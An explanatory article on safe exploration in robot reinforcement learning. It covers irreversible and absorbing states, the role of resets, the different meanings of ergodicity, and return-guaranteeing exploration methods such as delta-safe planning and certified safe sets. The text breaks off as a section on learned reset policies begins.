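# States a learning robot cannot leave: irreversible failure, resets and safe exploration in robot reinforcement learning

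## Unsafe, absorbing and reset states in robot learning

Robot reinforcement learning trains robots by trial and error. The robot acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Learning this way requires mistakes, and a physical robot cannot recover from some of them on its own. For example, a walking robot may fall on its back, or an arm may push the object it was practising with off the table. Practice then cannot resume until somebody helps.

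Research on safe exploration is about how a robot can try unfamiliar actions while keeping the chance of unacceptable outcomes low as it learns. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get back from any state it reaches. In practice, a person or a simulator often resets everything after each attempt, which hides the states that the robot could not have left by itself.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

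A state describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, such as the angles of its joints and the position of a mug. An action is what the robot does next, such as sending a command to its motors. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes partly at random. After each action the robot receives a reward, which is a number calculated by a rule that the task's designer fixed in advance. For instance, the reward could be 1 for every step that the mug stands on the table and 0 otherwise.

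A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. State B is reachable from state A if some policy takes the robot from A to B with positive probability.

The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Over unlimited time this total can be infinite, so most algorithms discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. Discounting also limits how much a permanent failure can lower the total. With γ = 0.99 and one point per step, an endless future is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, so losing the mug for good lowers the total by at most 100 points, the undiscounted reward for 100 steps of ordinary work. *Deep SPI* (2025) describes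 the discounted distribution of states as the long-run distribution of a process that restarts with probability 1 − γ at each step, whatever state it is in. A discount of 0.99 is therefore equivalent to an imaginary restart about every 100 steps.

An episode is one attempt at the task. In episodic training, an external reset follows every attempt: a person, a fixture, a simulator or a second machine puts the robot or the scene back in a starting state. Some papers call this a "hard reset" or "manual reset". In non-episodic training, the next attempt starts from wherever the last one ended. The textbook framework assumes episodic training. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) points out that in this framework the learner can draw a new starting state at any time, and that typical implementations do so thousands or millions of times.

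### States to avoid and states with no exit

An unsafe state is one that violates a stated safety constraint, whether or not the robot can leave it. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) uses the example of a car near a curb, where being on the curb is unsafe. A car a kilometre away can still avoid the curb. A car that is too close and going too fast has not yet touched it, but no steering or braking will keep the car off. Such a state is irrecoverable, meaning that it is not yet unsafe but no policy can avoid reaching an unsafe state from it.

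A robot can cross the boundary between the two well before anything visibly goes wrong. *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (2018) located this boundary for a simple model of a hopping robot by simulating every combination of hopping height and action on a fine grid. Below a normalised height of 0.675, a fall is certain even though the robot is still in the air, because every available action leads to a lower hop until the body hits the ground.

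In control theory, the viability kernel is the set of states from which a system can avoid failure forever. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that a controller has to stay within this set, because one that only checks whether its next step is a failure can reach a state where every possible next step is a failure.

Authors define "unsafe" differently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) applies it to both violations and irrecoverable states, while the narrower usage distinguishes the two. The paper also assumes that a violation follows within some fixed number of steps after entering an irrecoverable state, so a planner with perfect foresight over that many steps can avoid such states. This assumption is reasonable for a car approaching a curb, but less so for a robot that has driven too far from its charger, since its battery may last another hour.

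A state is irreversible if no policy can take the robot from it back to the starting region, and returnable if some policy can do so with a stated probability. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example, in which an arm pushes an object off the table and cannot retrieve it. An irreversible state need not involve any damage or violate a safety rule. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives a human parallel, a skier who avoids a slope because the valley below has no lift, even though the valley itself may be pleasant.

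An absorbing state is one that the system never leaves without outside intervention. It is the extreme case of an irreversible state. An arm that has lost its object can still move through many states, all of them irreversible, whereas a crashed helicopter stays in one. If a model tracks only the object and ignores the arm, all those arm positions become a single absorbing state, "object on the floor". Sometimes absorption is purely a modelling choice. *Safe Value Functions* moves the system into an absorbing state as soon as it fails, even if a real robot could have stood up again.

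In any situation, we can ask whether the robot can reach an unsafe state, whether it can still avoid one, and whether it can get back. The answers are independent enough that treating these as one question causes trouble.

| Situation | Can it reach an unsafe state? | Can it still avoid one? | Can it get back to the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in the middle of the table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gripper over its force limit, nothing damaged | Already there | Too late | Yes |
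| Hopping robot below the critical height | Yes | No | Only if it can stand up after the fall |
| Soft block on the floor, out of reach | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crashed helicopter | Already there | Too late | No |

The first column barely distinguishes the cases, because a robot with working motors can nearly always do harm somehow. Most of the disagreement in the field is about the other two. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) shows how much these two can differ with a toy spaceship that, in one state, can avoid failure forever but can no longer reach any other safe state.

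"No policy of the robot" is also a strong condition, because a robot may be stuck in practice only because its present policy is poor, when a better one would get it out. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) describes a small arm that twice hovered a centimetre or two above a cube it was supposed to pick up. The cube was within reach the whole time, but the rule that chose the arm's tasks would have sent it back to the same cube indefinitely. More practice could in principle fix this kind of failure, but no amount of practice would let the arm retrieve an object beyond its reach.

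### A mug on a table

Suppose an arm with a fixed policy practises pushing a mug, which can be at the table's centre C, at its edge E or on the floor F. At each step, a mug at the centre stays there with probability 0.8 and moves to the edge with probability 0.2. A mug at the edge returns to the centre with probability 0.6, stays with probability 0.3 and falls with probability 0.1. The arm cannot reach the floor, so F is absorbing.

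How long does the mug last? Write T_C and T_E for the mean number of steps until it falls, starting from the centre and from the edge. Each equals one step plus the mean time remaining afterwards:

T_C = 1 + 0.8 T_C + 0.2 T_E

T_E = 1 + 0.6 T_C + 0.3 T_E

The first equation simplifies to T_C = 5 + T_E. Putting this into the second gives 0.7 T_E = 4 + 0.6 T_E, so T_E = 40 and T_C = 45. A mug that starts at the centre falls after 45 steps on average.

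A mug at the edge falls, on average, only five steps sooner than one at the centre, because it usually returns to the centre first. In the terms above, E is returnable. Under this policy, the mug is still certain to fall eventually. If many arms ran the same exercise, about one mug in ten would still be on its table after 100 steps, and one in a hundred after 200.

### Three meanings of "ergodic"

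Papers on this subject often say that an environment is or is not "ergodic", and they do not all mean the same thing.

The literature on safe exploration follows Moldovan and Abbeel in calling an environment ergodic if every state is reachable from every other under some policy. Informally, any mistake can eventually be corrected. Moldovan and Abbeel note that most exploration algorithms assume this as if it were a harmless technicality, although a crashed robot helicopter cannot recover on its own. Textbooks call such environments "communicating". The floor violates this property because no policy leads from F to C.

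The textbook meaning of "ergodic" (also "recurrent") is stricter. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan, 2024) uses definitions from the standard works, which require every fixed deterministic policy to produce a single recurrent class, a set of states that the process keeps revisiting forever, and require that class to include every state. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) distinguishes the two notions by whether they refer to "every" policy or "some" policy. The mug fails this test too, since it visits C and E for a while and then never again.

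But a harmless world can fail the textbook condition too. If a rim around the table keeps the mug from reaching the floor, a policy of never touching the mug still leaves it at C if it began at C and at E if it began at E, which makes two recurrent classes. Failing the condition is therefore no sign of danger. The weaker "communicating" property is the one that bears on whether a robot can undo its mistakes.

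The third meaning of ergodicity comes from statistics. A reward process is ergodic if the average over one endless run equals the average over many parallel runs. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) argues that the difference matters because a robot's owner has one robot and sees one run, while the usual training objective averages over many. With a reward of 1 for each step on the table, the average across many mugs at step 100 is about 0.1. The average over one mug's endless run is 0, because the mug spends only a finite time on the table before it falls and stays on the floor. The strong form of the definition requires the two averages to be equal at every time step, and the absorbing floor makes them differ.

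Baumann and colleagues also define a weaker, asymptotic form of ergodicity, which compares the two averages only in the long run. They list absorbing "fatal" states as something that breaks ergodicity, but by their own theorem the asymptotic form holds whenever there is a single recurrent class and no fixed cycle. The mug example meets both conditions. Eventually every mug is on the floor, and both averages are 0. The asymptotic form fails only when runs can end differently, for instance if some mugs fall while others slide into a recess from which they cannot fall. The long-run average then depends on which of these happens in a given run.

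Theorists have reasons to assume that no state is absorbing. Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy, and the standard bounds on it, which Sayedana and colleagues quote, grow with the "diameter" of the process. The diameter is the expected time that the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. If the model includes the floor as an absorbing state, that time is infinite and the bound no longer limits regret. The regret itself also keeps growing, because once the mug has fallen, the learner loses a point at every later step, whatever it has learned.

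### The reset as an added transition

Suppose now that somebody looks in from time to time, and that a mug on the floor goes back to the centre with probability e per step. The floor is no longer absorbing. The mug spends 45 steps on the table on average, then 1/e steps on the floor, and the cycle repeats. The long-run share of time on the floor is

(1/e) / (45 + 1/e).

At e = 0.05 that is 20/65, or 31%. At e = 0.5 it is 2/47, or 4%.

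Every state is now reachable from every other, so the policy yields one recurrent class. Over a long run, the share of time one mug spends on the floor matches the share of many mugs found on the floor at a late moment. The policy still drops the mug after 45 steps on average. Because prompt help gets the mug back on the table sooner, it even raises the number of falls, from about 15 per thousand steps when the chance of help at each step is e = 0.05 to about 21 when e = 0.5. The faster recovery is worth the extra falls for a plastic mug, but not for a porcelain one or for the robot's own knee.

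Sharma and colleagues write the same device in general form. If p gives the ordinary probabilities of the next state and ρ the distribution of starting states, then training with occasional interventions follows

p̃(· | s, a) = (1 − ε) p(· | s, a) + ε ρ(·),

so that in each step a reset interrupts the run with probability ε, whatever the state. (For the mug it makes almost no difference whether resets come everywhere or only on the floor: at a rate of 0.01 both versions leave it on the floor 69% of the time.) Ordinary episodic training has a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, which puts ε between 0.001 and 0.01 and gives the robot a few seconds to a few minutes on its own. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a visit every few hours or days would be reasonable to arrange in real life, and that corresponds to one reset per 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

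*Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) turned this way of counting into a theorem, summarized as "episodicity means ergodicity". It treats the end of an episode as an ordinary state whose next transition leads to a new start. If the restart does not depend on the robot's last action and the average episode length is finite under every policy, then any state a policy visits lies within one episode of a restart. The process can therefore get from any such state to any other in at most two episodes, so it has a unique long-run distribution. A small random delay at the start of episodes removes any remaining fixed cycle.

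The theorem is correct, and it describes the training set-up, which includes the robot and its helper. A reset formally restores ergodicity by adding a transition from F to C that the arm cannot make. A person or the simulator's code has to move the mug. Xie and colleagues represent this in their formalism by giving the robot a special action that requests a reset, but the mug returns to C only if somebody responds. If the same policy is deployed where nobody responds, F is absorbing again.

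### Kinds of reset and their costs

"Reset" covers several operations that take very different amounts of effort. The easiest on real hardware moves only the robot's own body back to a starting pose, or home pose. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for training with few resets, uses ordinary motion planning to return the arm's gripper to a standard position between tasks, which needs no person and leaves the objects where they are. On Telrandhe and Sharma's home-built arm, which carries a cube from a taped square to a tray and back, this reset takes about five seconds. They had not planned to include it, but without it the policy for placing the cube failed five times out of five in continuous operation, because every demonstration it had learned from began at the home pose, while each new attempt began wherever the last one had stopped.

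A scene reset puts back the objects around the robot, and it usually requires a person's attention. For each attempt by their robot arm, Telrandhe and Sharma record the time in seconds, the total joint movement as a stand-in for wear, and any calls for human help. In a first ten-minute session, the arm made 11 attempts, succeeded in 6 and needed help once. Failed attempts took up 242 of the 434 seconds in which the arm was executing a policy. In later sessions, they compared two rules for when the arm should call for help. One rule took more human time, and most of the extra time was spent on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach.

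The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) lists four ways to reset a scene without a person: a general-purpose model can plan each reset from the current scene; someone can code the reset in advance; each task can have its own reset policy, a learned behaviour that returns the robot and scene to the start; or the robot can pick a next task that the current scene allows. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI agents reset real workstations by calling a series of ready-made manipulation skills, and they place the scene directly at the start of the hardest phase, such as inserting a pin.

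Methods in which the robot restores the scene itself save labour, but they change the meaning of "reset". The reset becomes a transition that the robot makes through its own actions, so it is possible only from states the robot can return from. An arm can put back a cube that is in the wrong corner of the table, but a person or a second machine with a longer reach must still retrieve a cube from under the table.

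A simulator reset overwrites some numbers in memory, which takes almost no time or effort. Wu and colleagues say this is why earlier simulation work on vision-language-action models (large pre-trained policies that map camera images and a spoken or written instruction to movements) neglected the problem of states a robot cannot leave. A simulator reset is also more thorough than any physical reset, because it undoes every effect of a failure, including damage. A person who puts a cracked mug back at the centre of the table restores only its position, and a stripped gear needs a spare part and several hours of work. A policy trained entirely with simulator resets has therefore practised only in a world where all damage is repaired within one step.

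Most proposals for how a robot should explore fall under five views. The first is that a robot should reject any exploratory plan that does not leave it a sufficiently high chance of returning. The second is that it should learn its own way back by training a reset policy alongside the task. The third, which is close to control engineering, is that escape routes should be computed in advance and enforced by a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would make an unsafe state unavoidable. The fourth and more pessimistic view is that an unaided learner cannot explore safely at all, because it may not discover a trap until it falls into it. It therefore needs a mentor, an outside agent, usually a person, whom it can ask what to do. The fifth and most permissive view is that failures are acceptable wherever somebody can repair them without too much expense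 or effort, and that researchers should focus on arranging such places.

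## The view that a robot should go only where it can come back

One way to deal with states a robot cannot leave is to keep it out of them. Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl (2007) proposed this as a general principle of robot behaviour in *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo*. Engineers usually write a separate rule for each danger, such as collisions or stairs. Kruusmaa and colleagues suspected that the worst outcomes are all ones the robot cannot undo. Falling down the stairs is bad because the robot does not know how to climb back up, and pushing a door shut is bad if the robot does not know how to open it. A robot that avoids whatever it cannot undo should therefore avoid many dangers that nobody has listed.

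They tested the idea on a Khepera, a wheeled robot 7 cm across with eight proximity sensors. The robot took a step, then the opposite step, and compared its sensor readings before and after. If it had pushed an object away, the object was farther off when the robot backed up, so the readings differed and the step counted as irreversible. The robot used these records to predict which later steps it could not undo. For comparison, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned from the same movements with a penalty for every collision. The two methods learned to predict collisions at about the same speed, in 200 to 300 steps when the robot only moved back and forth and in about 2,000 when it could also turn. This is a good result for the reversal method, since nothing in it refers to collisions and it could test a reversal only on every third step.

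The experiment also exposed a weakness in the test. The wheels sometimes got stuck on the uneven floor, and a stuck robot passes perfectly because it always ends up where it started. The test checks whether the robot can undo one step, not whether it can get home. Gavšin (2011), in *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions*, a doctoral thesis that develops the 2007 work, concedes two further limits. A robot guided by reversibility alone would do nothing in most environments, and some irreversible actions, such as cleaning a floor, are the robot's whole purpose. Gavšin's robot therefore follows its designer's specific rules first and uses reversibility only where no rule applies.

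### Getting home with probability δ

Moldovan and Abbeel turned the principle into a constraint on exploration. In one of their examples, a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter at first lifts it barely off the ground and sets it down again, staying low enough that it would land safely if switched off. The novice still tries unfamiliar things, but only while a safe return remains likely.

In their formal version, the robot leaves its home state s₀ and follows an exploration policy π_o. At a random time T somebody recalls it, perhaps because fuel is running low, and it switches to a return policy π_r. The robot is unsure how the world works, so it holds a belief β, which is a probability distribution over possible worlds, each with its own transition probabilities P. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

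E_β [ Pr(π_r reaches s₀ from S_T in world P) ] ≥ δ,

where S_T is the state in which the recall finds the robot, and the average also runs over the different ways the exploration could go. With δ = 0.9, the robot may follow a plan on which one recall in ten would fail. Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose δ because insisting on certainty would rule out almost everything: most real systems have some tiny chance of breaking through bad luck. They give the recall a fixed chance of 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.999, it comes after about 1,000 steps on average, and the robot cannot plan around a known deadline.

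This definition is more complicated than one would like. Moldovan and Abbeel considered three simpler ones and found a counterexample to each.

Whether a state or action is safe depends on what the robot plans to do, so safety can't be reduced to a list of permitted states and actions. In the paper's counterexample, one policy is safe at level 0.8, while another takes the same first action and passes through the same state but is certain to end in a dead end. The number of visits also matters. If a ledge has a one-in-ten chance of giving way at each crossing, a robot that crosses it once has a 90% chance of staying up, but a robot that crosses it ten times has only a 35% chance.

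The definition above requires one return policy that works well enough across all the worlds the robot considers possible. Another simplification would be to check each world separately for a way home, but this test can approve unsafe states. Suppose a valley has two passages, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the robot does not know which is which. A return policy exists in either world, so the valley passes the test with certainty, but the robot has to pick a passage and will be wrong half the time.

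Averaging the possible worlds into a single model can make a robot overestimate its chance of getting home, because it replaces a fixed but unknown fact with a new random draw on every attempt. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is either locked or unlocked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, every push opens the door with probability 0.5, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get home eventually. In reality, a locked door stays locked however often the robot pushes, so the chance of getting home is only 0.5.

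Moldovan and Abbeel proved that the problem is NP-hard under the correct definition, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. Their proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations. They translate the formula into a map on which the way from a state S back to home D leads through one state per clause. The robot can leave a clause's state only if at least one of the variables or negations in that clause is true, and it treats all assignments as equally likely. If the robot goes from D to S and waits there, it has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one assignment opens a complete path, that is, exactly when the formula can be satisfied. With k variables, the chance is then at least 2^(−k), so setting δ to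 this value decides the 3SAT problem. The construction shows that even checking one given excursion can be hard, but it gives little indication of how hard the problem is on typical terrain at δ = 0.9.

### A version that a computer can solve

Moldovan and Abbeel's way out is to replace the constraint with a stricter one that is easy to check. A plan that meets the stricter constraint is certain to meet the original, at the price of rejecting some plans that were acceptable. They do use the averaged model after all, but with a charge for uncertainty. Write p for the average of the transition probabilities P. The charge for action a in state s is

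σ(s, a) = Σ_s′ E_β [ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ].

The term σ is zero where the robot knows what its action will do and negative elsewhere. The averaged model overestimates the robot's chance of getting home when a next state is less likely than average in the possible worlds where that state offers a good way home. The chance of getting home from any state lies between 0 and 1, which limits how large this error can be, and σ corrects for the largest possible error at every step.

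If the robot believes the door is unlocked with probability q, each push carries a penalty of σ = −2q(1 − q), and the corrected model estimates the chance of getting home as 2q − 1. The true chance is q, so the estimated chance of failure is twice the real one. For q = 0.9, the model estimates a 0.8 chance of getting home instead of 0.9, and for q = 0.5, it estimates 0 instead of 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their terrain experiments. Halving the penalty would make the estimate for the door exactly right.

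The planning then splits into two problems. The robot first solves the return problem. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching home, pays σ for each uncertain move on the way, and looks for the best return policy. The value v(s) of this policy is a lower bound on the chance of getting home from s. The robot then solves the exploration problem, in which it maximises its ordinary reward plus a bonus for visiting poorly known places, subject to

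E [ Σ_t γ^t ( (1 − γ) v(S_t) + γ σ(S_t, A_t) ) ] ≥ δ.

The first term is the chance of getting home, averaged over possible recall times, and the second penalizes uncertain moves on the way out. The split works because the return policy appears in the constraint only through v, so the best return policy can be found without knowing where the exploration will lead. Linear programming solves both problems. The robot takes one step, updates its belief with what it has seen, and plans again.

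### The rover that learned more by being careful

The main test used a simulated rover on real elevation data from Mars, covering 2 km by 1 km in squares of 20 m. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. It measured the height of the surrounding terrain from a distance, more accurately at closer range. Moldovan and Abbeel let it drive for 15,000 steps and measured how much it had learned by how far the entropy of its height map fell.

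| Required chance of return, δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

Even the most cautious rover in the table learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained one, and the rover with δ = 0.70 learned eleven times as much. The safety constraint increased exploration, even though it only removes options, because the unconstrained rover soon drove into a crater and spent its remaining steps there. Its exploration method heads for whatever is least known, and the proof that this is efficient assumes that the robot can always get back out, which is false on this terrain. A rover that canet home can still explore everything reachable from there, which is most of what is left to learn. Imposing the constraint on the averaged model without σ did as badly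 as having no constraint, even at δ = 0.98.

This is the best argument for the view because it holds even if losing a rover doesn't matter. The Mars figures come from one stretch of terrain, but Moldovan and Abbeel found the same effect in many randomly generated grid worlds, where the constrained explorers uncovered a larger share of the map. Judging by the table, more caution is not always better. At δ = 0.98 the rover learned roughly a fifth as much as at δ = 0.70, and at δ = 1 safe exploration was no longer possible.

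### Certifying a state before visiting it

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, made the problem easier by separating two questions that Moldovan and Abbeel had treated together. Their robot knows where each action leads but not which places are safe. Every state s has a number r(s), such as a measure of the ground's steepness, and the robot must stay where r(s) is at least a threshold h.

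The robot has to judge a state before entering it, so it must infer that state's safety from the states it has already visited. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the safety number changes by at most L per unit of distance. If a measured state is at least 0.5 above the threshold and L is 0.1 per metre, then everything within five metres is safe too. The measurements are noisy, so the robot fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a margin of error for every state, including unvisited ones. The margin widens with distance from past measurements. The robot counts a state as safe only if the pessimistic end of the estimate still implies that it is safe.

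Safety alone is not enough, since a safe state may have no safe way out. Two operators deal with this. The reachable operator takes a set of states X and adds every state that one action can reach from X:

R_reach(X) = X ∪ {s : some action leads from a state in X to s}.

The returnable operator works backwards. Given a set S of states believed safe and a target set X, it adds the members of S from which one action leads into X:

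R_ret(S, X) = X ∪ {s in S : some action leads from s into X}.

Repeating this step until the set stops changing gives all the states from which the robot can return to X without leaving S. The robot may enter a new state only if the state is believed to be safe and the robot can get there from the old set and back. The enlarged set then becomes the starting point for the next expansion. Within this set, the robot considers the states where a good measurement would let it certify more states as safe, and heads for the most uncertain one.

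Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, where the user chooses η, the robot never enters an unsafe state during the run. They also prove that, with the same probability, it certifies everything that any cautious robot could have certified to the chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. The second guarantee matters because a robot that never moves would satisfy the first.

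The Mars experiment compared the full method with versions that each lacked one part, on an area of 120 m by 70 m with a hill and a crater. The full method covered over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. Without the return requirement, the rover soon reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target. With the return requirement but no safety threshold, it drove over the edge of the crater. Without the preference for measurements that could show new ground to be safe, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

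*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) later applied the same operators to places whose safety changes with time. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) also keeps the operators but directs exploration towards a goal, so that the robot does not certify ground it does not need. Its method needs 2.5 times fewer measurements than the 2016 method to find a first safe path.

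### When the robot does not know where its actions lead

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops the generous assumption that a rover knows exactly where each action will take it. It also drops the separate safety number and counts a state as safe if the robot can get from it to a state already known to be safe. The robot does know that similar actions in similar states have similar outcomes, within fixed limits, so each move it has made restricts where an untried move could end. If the robot tries an action a short distance from where it used the same action before, the result must lie within a certain radius of the earlier result. Several past moves give several such regions, and the true outcome lies where they overlap. The robot takes an untried action only if the entire overlap is inside the set of states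 known to be safe.

The guarantee is then certain instead of probable, as long as the limits on similarity are correct and the same action in the same state always has the same result. The tests were small and used a simulated robot that jumped along a line. In one, the ground got muddier away from the centre until the robot could no longer move, and a robot exploring at random got stuck after a few jumps. In the other, the robot could make only short jumps, and the nearby hills sloped back towards the centre. A robot exploring at random did not get stuck there, and it learned faster than one that chose at random among actions certified as safe. Bıyık and colleagues' full method, which picks the most informative safe action, did better than both. These results qualify the lesson from Mars, because they show that the return requirement helps exploration where the robot can easily get trapped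 but can slow learning where it is unlikely to get stuck.

Real robots also slip, so *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extended the operators to movements with random results and known probabilities. A state now counts as returnable if some action has a chance of bringing the robot closer to the old safe set and no chance of taking it out of the returnable set. Since there are finitely many states, a robot that always takes such an action eventually gets back with probability 1. For the way out, a matching arrival rule requires every square where the robot might land to be returnable, because it may miss the one it aimed for.

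The 80 trials took place in eight simulated landscapes, where the robot moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise slid off diagonally. The new method reached the goal in every trial without a safety violation. The comparison method, the goal-directed algorithm from 2019 with an added safety check before each move, succeeded in 35% of trials and entered unsafe ground in the other 65%. The difference is large partly because the slipping was extreme and the older algorithm had no model of it, but it does show that a return path calculated for perfect steering is of little use when the robot often slips.

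The method loses its guarantee of return on more realistic problems. For continuous positions, Shinde and colleagues keep the checks on safety and arrival but drop the check on return, because tracking the returnable set would take too much computation. In 425 simulated runs, this version reached the goal in 70% and violated safety in 7%, while the comparison method reached the goal in 42% and violated safety in 50%. The remaining 23% of the new version's runs did neither. They also tested an arm that had to push through a group of containers with unknown weights, where tipping one too far counted as unsafe. It succeeded in up to 82% of simulated trials, and a real arm with a spatula got through two arrangements of weighted crisp cans without knocking any over. But with several movable objects, the method again cannot guarantee a way back, since an object the arm has pushed may block its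 return path. This is a serious gap for the view, because household and warehouse robots spend most of their time moving objects.

### Does the guarantee survive many plans?

The δ-safe guarantee covers a single plan, but Moldovan and Abbeel's robot makes a new plan after every step. Suppose that each plan has a 0.95 chance of leaving the robot able to get home, and that the robot incurs the full 5% risk before replacing the plan. If the risks are independent, the chance that the robot can still get home is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 after ten plans and 0.08 after fifty. The definition allows this because each new plan may carry another 5% risk, regardless of the risks already taken. The published algorithm makes the problem slightly worse by setting s₀ to the robot's current state at the start of each cycle. Each plan therefore provides only for a return to where that plan began, and the robot would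 need a chain of such returns to reach its original starting point.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes safe exploration from the rest of safe reinforcement learning by the requirement that every intermediate policy be safe, as well as the final one. A constant δ per plan is too weak to meet this standard. To keep a 95% chance of staying safe over ten plans, each plan would need a safety level of about 99.5%.

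The erosion is probably much slower than in the worst case. A robot that replans after one step has taken only the risk of that step, while the allowance was meant to cover the time until recall, about 1,000 steps in the Mars experiment. If the rover with δ = 0.70 had used its full allowance every 1,000 steps, its chance of still being free after 15,000 steps would have been 0.7¹⁵, or half a percent. Yet this rover learned the most, so the real risk must have been far below the permitted one, because the term σ exaggerates the danger. δ was therefore a poor guide to how safe the rover actually was.

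Turchetta and colleagues answer this objection better with a theorem that covers the whole run. It requires the true safety number to lie within the estimated margins for all states and at all times. If that holds, no amount of further exploration can lead to a violation, so there are no per-step risks to multiply. The margins must be very wide, however. They extend √β standard deviations either side of the estimate, and the theorem's formula for β contains the term 300 γ_t log³(t/η), where γ_t is the most information that t measurements could provide. For η = 0.05, this term already exceeds 8,000 γ_t at the first measurement. In the Mars experiment, Turchetta and colleagues instead fixed β at 2, which gives margins of 1.4 standard deviations, and they state that this aims at safety in each round, not over the whole run. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 8% of true values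 fall below the lower end of such a margin. The rover had some extra protection because it treated slopes above 25 degrees as unsafe, although it could climb slopes of 30 degrees.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, also prove a guarantee that covers all time steps together. They use a simpler estimator, and their margins depend on the number of states only through its logarithm. The view requires joint guarantees of this kind, because a user who sees "95% safe" on a robot will reasonably take it to cover the whole job.

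### What the robot must know before it starts

All these methods need an initial set of safe states, because without one even the robot's first action would be a risk. Most robots can easily meet this requirement, since they start from a charging dock, a home pose or a flat piece of ground. Turchetta and colleagues note that a single state with an action that leads back to itself is enough.

The requirement that knowledge carry over from one state to another is harder to meet. These methods would not help a robot that could learn about a cliff only by going over it. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover sees the terrain ahead, and the other methods assume that the quantity they use to judge safety changes smoothly between states. But many of the dangers a robot faces are abrupt. Moving a mug two centimetres can be enough to send it off the edge of a table. The usual reply is that engineers can choose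 a quantity that does change smoothly, such as the distance to the edge. Shinde and colleagues did something similar for containers that a robot arm might tip over. A container's tipping angle stays at zero until the arm touches it, so they added a term that rises as the arm approaches. This works well, but it requires somebody to have foreseen the danger, and reversibility was originally attractive because it would not require such foresight.

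The methods also need to know how smooth the world is. Bıyık and colleagues take the limits on similarity as given, and point out that cautious estimates only slow exploration. With Gaussian processes, the corresponding settings need tuning, which Turchetta and colleagues had to do to get both safety and useful exploration. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the violations and failures in their continuous tests to poorly chosen settings. They obtained some of the settings by sampling the whole landscape densely beforehand, which is possible in a simulator but hardly practical for a robot on new ground. The safety guarantee depends on these limits and settings, and the robot has no safe way to discover that they are wrong.

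These methods also become slow on large problems. The Mars map in the 2012 experiment had 5,000 squares, and computers of the time needed several seconds to plan each step. The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. Murali and colleagues avoided these slow updates by estimating safety from a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement changes only the stored totals for states within a fixed radius, however many measurements came before. On simulated grids and Martian terrain data, their method found nearly three times as many safe states as the Gaussian-process baseline in a fraction of the time, with no violations.

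That reply is more convincing for rovers than for arms. The constant overhead depends on dividing the world into a finite grid, and the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. A map needs only two coordinates, but an arm with seven joints and 100 positions per joint has 10¹⁴ configurations, not counting the objects on the table. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method has to explore a boundary of exponentially growing size, because it never extrapolates beyond what its assumptions allow. Larger problems seem to require either giving up the explicit return guarantee, as Shinde and colleagues did, or letting the robot learn from experience how to get back, without a proof.

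Defenders of the view can accept most of this and still keep the constraint. Designers can aim for returnability even where no algorithm can certify it, and the Mars results give a reason to care about it that is unrelated to the robot's price. Gavšin's worry about robots that do nothing is also much weaker when returnability limits exploration and a separate reward drives it. It remains open whether always being able to return makes a robot safe, since it might do a lot of harm on the way and still return.

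## The view that a robot should learn its own way back

A seven-jointed arm has too many configurations for a planner to certify one by one, but it can practise getting back as it practises its task. On this view, a robot should train two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy then tries to undo the result so the next attempt can begin. The robot needs no map and no model of where its actions lead. Both policies learn by trial and error, so algorithms already used to train simulated robots to run or push things can train them without dividing the world into a grid.

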